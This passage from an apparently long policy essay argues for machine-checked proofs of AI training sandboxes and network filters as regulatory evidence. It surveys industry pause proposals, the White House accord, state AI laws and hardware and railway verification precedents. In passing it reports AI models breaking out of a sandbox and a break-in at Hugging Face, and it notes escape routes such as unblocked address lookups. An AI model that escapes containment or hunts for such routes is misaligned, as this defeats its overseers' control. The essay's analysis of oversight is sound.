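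These pauses show that developers sometimes slow down without waiting for their rivals, contrary to what the game predicts with a disaster cost of 100. Widely reported break-ins had probably raised the cost they expected to bear. But the training pauses came after something had gone wrong and lasted days or weeks, so they are good evidence that a company will accept a short delay to fix a known problem, but weak evidence that it would accept six months to look for unknown ones.

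### A call to slow down together

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive proposed something more ambitious. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that developers must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He blames commercial incentives for a possible "race to the bottom". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* sets out the steps:

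1. Developers give independent evaluators the same access to their systems as employees have.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with governments involved where necessary.
3. Democratic countries seek agreement with authoritarian governments, which Amodei expects to be much harder.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow down and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the full plan, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

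The second step involves both of the difficulties in the game. A company that agrees to slow down gives up part of the prize, and its rivals can't easily tell whether it has kept its word. The New Indian Express compares this with the nuclear test ban of 1963, which left out underground tests because nobody could detect them from a distance. From outside, a data centre training a better model looks the same as one answering users' questions. An agreement to run models only in verified sandboxes would require each company to give up less than a limit on speed would, and it would be easier to check, at least for machines that can attest to what they are running. But it wouldn't slow the growth of capabilities.

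Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to limit progress may be breaking it. Amodei wants an exemption. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the plan would protect Anthropic and other large companies from newcomers who can't afford to comply with the rules. It also questions the independence of METR, a likely evaluator, because some of its money came from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Proofs could partly address both complaints. If developers published a verified sandbox, a newcomer could use it without paying to prove it again, and anyone could rerun the proof checker without having to trust an evaluator.

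Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that the company asking everyone to slow down is currently winning. That gives trailing companies a reason to refuse, but it doesn't show that Amodei is insincere, since the race model also implies that the leader is in the best position to be careful.

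Governments showed little interest in slowing down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Donald Trump replied, "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. People who think that only the winner matters will accept almost any risk to win, which leaves little room for agreement. ARIA had concluded by May that timely agreement on gatekeepers was becoming less likely.

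### What the companies have signed

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that tests them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements.

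One promise in the White House AI accord is very close to a formal specification. Each company agrees to "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. An engineer could turn part of this into the requirement that no exposed computer may contact the internet, and prove that a system meets it. But the auditor only has to assess whether the controls are operating as intended, and testing a sample of cases could be enough for that. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, and the July break-out still happened. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, so two companies could pass audits of very different quality.

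| Commitment | Who has made it | What they must do | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 version | Anthropic | Publish plans for safety work and reports on risk | The company's own reports |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Give outsiders access similar to an employee's | The evaluators' findings |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Set up controls, an internal team, an outside audit and a board committee | An audit or evaluation |
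| Shared limits on progress | Nobody yet | Slow down together | Not settled |

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes. None of the published terms calls for a formal proof, but the evaluators could ask for one. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Depending on the task, evaluators can see source code, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models. With that access, an evaluator could check whether a proof's specification makes sense and whether the company runs the software the proof covers.

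OpenAI was under pressure when it announced the agreements. California had sued it that week, claiming that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If such lawsuits succeed, they will raise the cost a developer expects to bear, which determines the outcome of the game.

*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, describes four versions of a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause if they find any. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the other three, developers agree to pause together, accept a single auditor whose findings can stop them all, or are legally required to pause. The pauses of 2026 resemble the weakest version. The accord provides for auditors, but they cannot make anyone stop.

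Its signatories have at least accepted deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also aim for their board committees to have met by then. A year-long sandbox proof can't be ready by those dates, but the standards could name the properties that the companies intend to prove later. The law firm Arnold & Porter warns in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments like these can shape what people later regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies outside the agreement.

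## Making verification a condition of deployment

None of the White House accord's signatories has promised a formal proof, but a government could require one before a company trains or releases a model. Chip makers, a metro operator and aircraft manufacturers already use formal proof, though no law required them to start.

### A division error that cost $475 million

Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, got some divisions wrong because five entries in the lookup table it used to compute quotients held 0 instead of 2. For 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 it gave about 1.33374, when the right answer is about 1.33382. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, noticed errors in his own calculations and reported the fault in October 1994. Intel estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would meet the error once in 27,000 years, and at first it replaced chips only for customers who could show that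 they needed the accuracy. After a public outcry, it offered everyone a replacement in December and set aside $475 million for the cost.

Financial loss pushed chipmakers to verify their designs. Random tests were unlikely to find the division fault in Intel's chips, and Intel couldn't repair chips it had already sold. Intel's rival AMD had researchers prove the division routine of its K5 processor correct in 1995, before that chip went on sale. Division suits proof because a published standard already defined the right answer for every pair of numbers, which is their quotient rounded in a specified way. Chips also suit proof because their design stops changing once production starts.

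Later, proof began to replace tests. Kaivola and colleagues at Intel reported in 2009 that they had formally verified the part of the Core i7 processor that executes instructions, and had dropped the usual test campaign for that part. The work took about 20 person-years, which at $250,000 per person-year is $5 million, about a hundredth of the cost of the Pentium fault.

### Driverless trains under Paris

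On a driverless metro, nobody on board can brake if the software fails. RATP, the public company that runs the Paris metro, had already used proofs on speed-control software that entered service on a busy suburban line in 1989, because tests alone had not convinced its engineers. For Line 14, which opened in October 1998, the supplier Matra Transport planned from the start to use proofs.

Matra's engineers used the B method. They began with a short abstract description, in which two trains never occupy the same stretch of track, and refined it step by step into a program. Each step produced statements to prove, much as in the seL4 refinement proof. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who devised the method, later reported that the project involved 86,000 lines of code and 27,800 statements, about 92% of which software proved automatically. People proved the rest in 7.1 person-months. The developers skipped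 unit tests, which check each small piece of a program separately, and reported finding no bugs in the proved code afterwards.

This time, verification happened because the buyer, RATP, demanded it. RATP could refuse the system and would have had to answer for a crash. Its demands went beyond the law, since a 2001 European railway standard only "highly recommended" formal methods for the most critical software. The problem was also unusually manageable, because trains on a closed track have few ways to move and a stopped train is usually safe.

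### Proof in place of tests on aircraft

Aircraft makers have to convince a regulator that an aircraft is safe before it can carry passengers. DO-178C, an industry standard from December 2011 that American and European regulators accept, lists what aircraft software developers should show. Its supplement DO-333 explains when a formal proof can replace tests, but doesn't require one.

Manufacturers may want to replace some tests with proofs because the tests are so demanding. If a software failure could bring down the aircraft, testers must show that each condition in each decision can change the outcome by itself. For a decision such as "a and (b or c)", that takes at least four tests, and flight software contains thousands of decisions. Airbus had already replaced some unit tests with proofs on the A380, under the previous version of the standard. In a comparison that Miller, Whalen and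 Cofer published in 2010, engineers who used an automatic proof method on part of a drone's flight-control software found 12 errors, while a team that tested the same software took longer and found none.

The motive for using proof was to reduce testing costs, which were high because of regulation. An AI regulator could create the same incentive by demanding strict evidence that a system meets a precise requirement and accepting proof as one form of that evidence. It would still have to require some tests, as DO-333 does for aircraft software, because a proof can't show that the real hardware behaves like the model.

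These precedents apply well to a network filter or a sandbox, which has a narrow job that engineers can specify, but poorly to a language model. Unlike Matra, developers mostly build their sandboxes for themselves, so no outside buyer can reject one.

### What the laws accept as evidence

Laws on frontier AI mostly ask how a company manages risk, and leave the company to choose its evidence.

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing (attacking them to find weaknesses), and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can run its own evaluations and make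 a developer restrict or withdraw a model. Because the Act requires adversarial testing, a proof could add to the tests but not replace them.

Unlike California and New York, Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028, under SB 315 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Wilson Sonsini, the auditor must see unredacted documents and checks whether the developer complies with the law's requirements for its safety framework. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended.

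A developer can make a proof matter to an audit by promising one in its framework. If the framework says that agents will run only in a sandbox with a machine-checked proof, an auditor who does the job properly will have to find out whether they do. A test report may be enough to satisfy a vaguer promise of "appropriate containment". According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the framework must also cover the company's internal use of its models, so the promise could apply before release.

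MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York lawmakers also considered a duty to hire third-party auditors, but removed it from the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new office administering the Act can write rules, including further reporting requirements, so it could perhaps ask for information about proofs. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is less than the likely cost of a verified sandbox.

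California's SB 813 sets up independent verification organisations to assess AI systems, under what Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes as a voluntary framework. It takes effect on 1 January, and the state has until January 2028 to certify the first organisations. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on the same day as AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. An earlier version of SB 813, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, would have created "advanced" standards for systems that go well beyond the legal minimum. Machine-checked proofs would suit such a standard.

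| Law | Evidence it asks for | Who checks | Would a formal proof count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model evaluations, including adversarial tests, and measures against systemic risk | The European Commission | As extra evidence, but not instead of the tests |
| Illinois SB 315 | A safety framework, risk assessments and a yearly audit from 2028 | An independent auditor, with state enforcement | Yes, especially if the framework promises one |
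| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | A voluntary outside assessment | Certified organisations and registered auditors | If the assessment standards allow it |
| New York RAISE Act | A safety framework, reports and disclosure statements | A state office and the attorney general | As supporting evidence only, unless new rules say more |

A developer can often use the same evidence for several laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers the company's duties under both EU rules and California's main frontier AI law.

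### Who would have to show what

Congress could replace or add to these rules in 2027. Two members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The original bill would have barred states from placing new obligations on developers in areas including third-party audits, which could have stopped other states from copying Illinois. On 19 November, one of the sponsors released a summary of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the politics to change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

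AI companies have proposed their own rules, which differ on who has the burden of proof. Anthropic's October draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Officials would have to show that a model was dangerous, so a developer could release one without evidence either way.

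By 30 November Amodei was calling for more, including compulsory tests by public agencies or licensed third parties, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He also proposed that the government be able to block training or deployment when capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. OpenAI published its own plan within hours. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the plan calls for companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a capability threshold, but leaves open who would enforce this.

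A proof requirement makes sense only under a rule that makes the developer show that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's plan illustrates the need for evidence that outsiders can check. It suggests basing the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published scores because they come from its internal code.

### A proof inside a safety case

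A formal proof doesn't have to be the only evidence that a system is safe. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI said it had begun to use safety cases.

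*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments for a model's safety by their main claim. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. A verified sandbox supports the argument from control. Proving that a model would behave well would require a theorem about the network itself, and such a theorem is much further off.

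Suppose a developer claims that a model cannot contact outside systems during a training run. The argument might consist of five steps.

1. Under the network's settings, no exposed computer may contact the internet. (a proof)
2. The software that enforces these settings works. (a proof)
3. The machines run this software with these settings. (attestation)
4. The description of the network includes every route out. (inspection, and attacks by test agents)
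5. The hardware and the proof checker work as assumed. (tests, and a second checker)

If all five steps are true, the claim follows, so its chance of failing is at most the sum of the steps' individual chances of failing, even if the failures are related. As an invented example, suppose reviewers put the chance of failure at 5% for each of the first two steps without a proof, 0.1% for the third, 2% for the fourth and 0.1% for the fifth. The claim's chance of failing is then at most 12.2%. Proving the first two steps reduces this limit to about 2.2%, with any doubt about the proofs themselves counted under the other steps. Almost all the remaining doubt is about missing routes, such as the address lookups that OpenAI's filter failed to block in September.

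Someone therefore has to look for missing routes, and OpenAI's guidelines assign that job. 卜 describes the process in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A colleague who didn't write the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a "dissent report", and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If a new flaw undermines the case, the company must be ready to pause every affected run. A proof would help identify those runs because it comes with a list of assumptions, and any run whose proof relied on the assumption that failed would have to stop.

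Only insiders hold vetoes, though auditors are to have enough access to verify the safety case. An older essay, *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, gives a reason for wanting outside pressure. It found that none of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had clearly committed to making such cases at the time. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's real-world safety is "probably infeasible", but that a safety case should be clear and checkable, and ideally put a limit on the probability of catastrophe. That view is compatible with proving a few steps of a safety case.

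### What a regulator would need

First, the regulator and the developers would need to agree on a specification. Engineers from manufacturers and regulators wrote the aviation standards together, and a similar committee could write the rule about exposed computers and define terms such as "contact". The general rule should be public so that outsiders can point out what it misses, while each company keeps its own network map confidential.

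The regulator should also rerun each proof on its own machines with at least two independent proof checkers, and keep the files so that it can check them again if someone finds a bug like the one in Lean's kernel. This would make it less dependent on the companies it oversees. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on Senator McNerney's website, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The investigators also relied on a model from the same family as the attackers, whereas a proof checker doesn't need a language model.

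Reviewing the assumptions requires staff with access to the company's engineers, who may know about a connection missing from the diagrams. OpenAI's new outside assessors may not have enough access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, as saying that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Regulators may also lack staff. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists the capacity to review safety cases as one of the main obstacles to using them, and formal specifications would make recruitment harder.

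Finally, the deployment rules have to cover updates. If only the code changes, a new machine-checked proof could be enough. People would review any change to the specification or the assumptions before it takes effect. A developer could install an emergency repair without a proof, but would have to suspend the riskiest work until the proof is ready. Without that exception, a developer might leave a known flaw in place to keep its certificate valid.

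### Starting with narrow components

No one can yet specify most of what people want from an AI system, so a law that required proof of the whole system would be either impossible to obey or so vague that anything would satisfy it. A law could start with components that, like Line 14's software, are small and have a clear job and requirements that rarely change.

OpenAI's guidelines already contain several candidates. The Indian Express reports that the company wants developers to keep records of what agents do in storage that nobody can alter afterwards. An engineer could specify that as follows:

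for every tool call, a complete record exists before the call takes effect, and no later operation changes or deletes it

The boundary of the training network and the rule that stops a run after an unanswered alert are equally good candidates for verification. Other guidelines are poor candidates. For example, OpenAI wants to avoid rewarding models for cheating in training and to track whether they recognise tests, but nobody has a formal definition of cheating or of recognising a test.

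A narrow rule would also show how much proofs cost and how often they fail, before anyone relies on them for something harder. A regulator could begin as aviation did, by accepting proofs in place of some tests, and then require them once at least one verified component has worked in a real data centre. But if automated AI researchers arrive in 2028, a requirement introduced this way may come too late. It would therefore make sense to set its date in advance and let the regulator postpone it only by giving public reasons.

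### A certificate for the wrong thing

The public could mistake a proof about a sandbox for a proof that the AI is safe. Certified software has caused harm before by doing what its requirements specified. On Boeing's 737 MAX, a function called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and two crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. Engineers could probably have proved that the software met its requirements.

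A regulator can reduce this danger by controlling what companies may claim. A certificate could state that "this sandbox has no permitted route to the internet" and list the assumptions behind that claim, and the law could forbid companies from advertising the model itself as verified. Managers might still relax other safeguards once they had the certificate, so the regulator would have to keep requiring monitoring and attacks by test agents, even though developers would like to save the money.

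### Small companies and distant ones

Large companies could also benefit from a mandate that their smaller rivals can't afford. On the earlier estimate, a verified sandbox would cost about $6–10.5 million in labour and computing. New York's RAISE Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The sandbox would cost a company at that threshold 1–2% of its revenue, but it would cost a start-up with revenue of $20 million at least 30%. Exempting start-ups protects competition, but one of them might train a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act instead covers anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, a threshold that indicates danger better than revenue does. A government could pay for one verified sandbox and let everybody use it, so that each company would only have to prove that its own settings comply.

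Different rules in different states would raise the cost further. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued in a December debate that inconsistent requirements burden smaller businesses most. A developer who must prove that a system meets two states' specifications needs to prove only the stricter one if it implies the other, but no single system can satisfy two specifications that conflict.

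Developers in other countries are harder to regulate. A country can refuse to let them sell to its residents, but it can't inspect a data centre abroad, and anyone can run a model with published weights outside a sandbox. Amodei wants to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, so that American companies keep a lead and have time to be careful. This might slow Chinese developers, but it wouldn't make them verify anything, and it could make it harder to reach the international agreement Amodei also wants. Some American politicians think containing the most powerful systems is the wrong goal. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

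Governments could protect some likely targets regardless of which AI attacks them. For example, a law could require every DNA synthesiser sold in a country to print only signed sequences and to come with a proof that its software enforces this. This would work equally well against an American model, a Chinese model or a stolen copy of either. The same approach could cover the control systems of power stations and water works, whose owners already answer to regulators. An attacker could still use an unprotected synthesiser in another country, so the DNA rule would need to apply wherever companies make or sell the machines. That would require agreement from far fewer parties than a rule covering everyone who can run an AI model.
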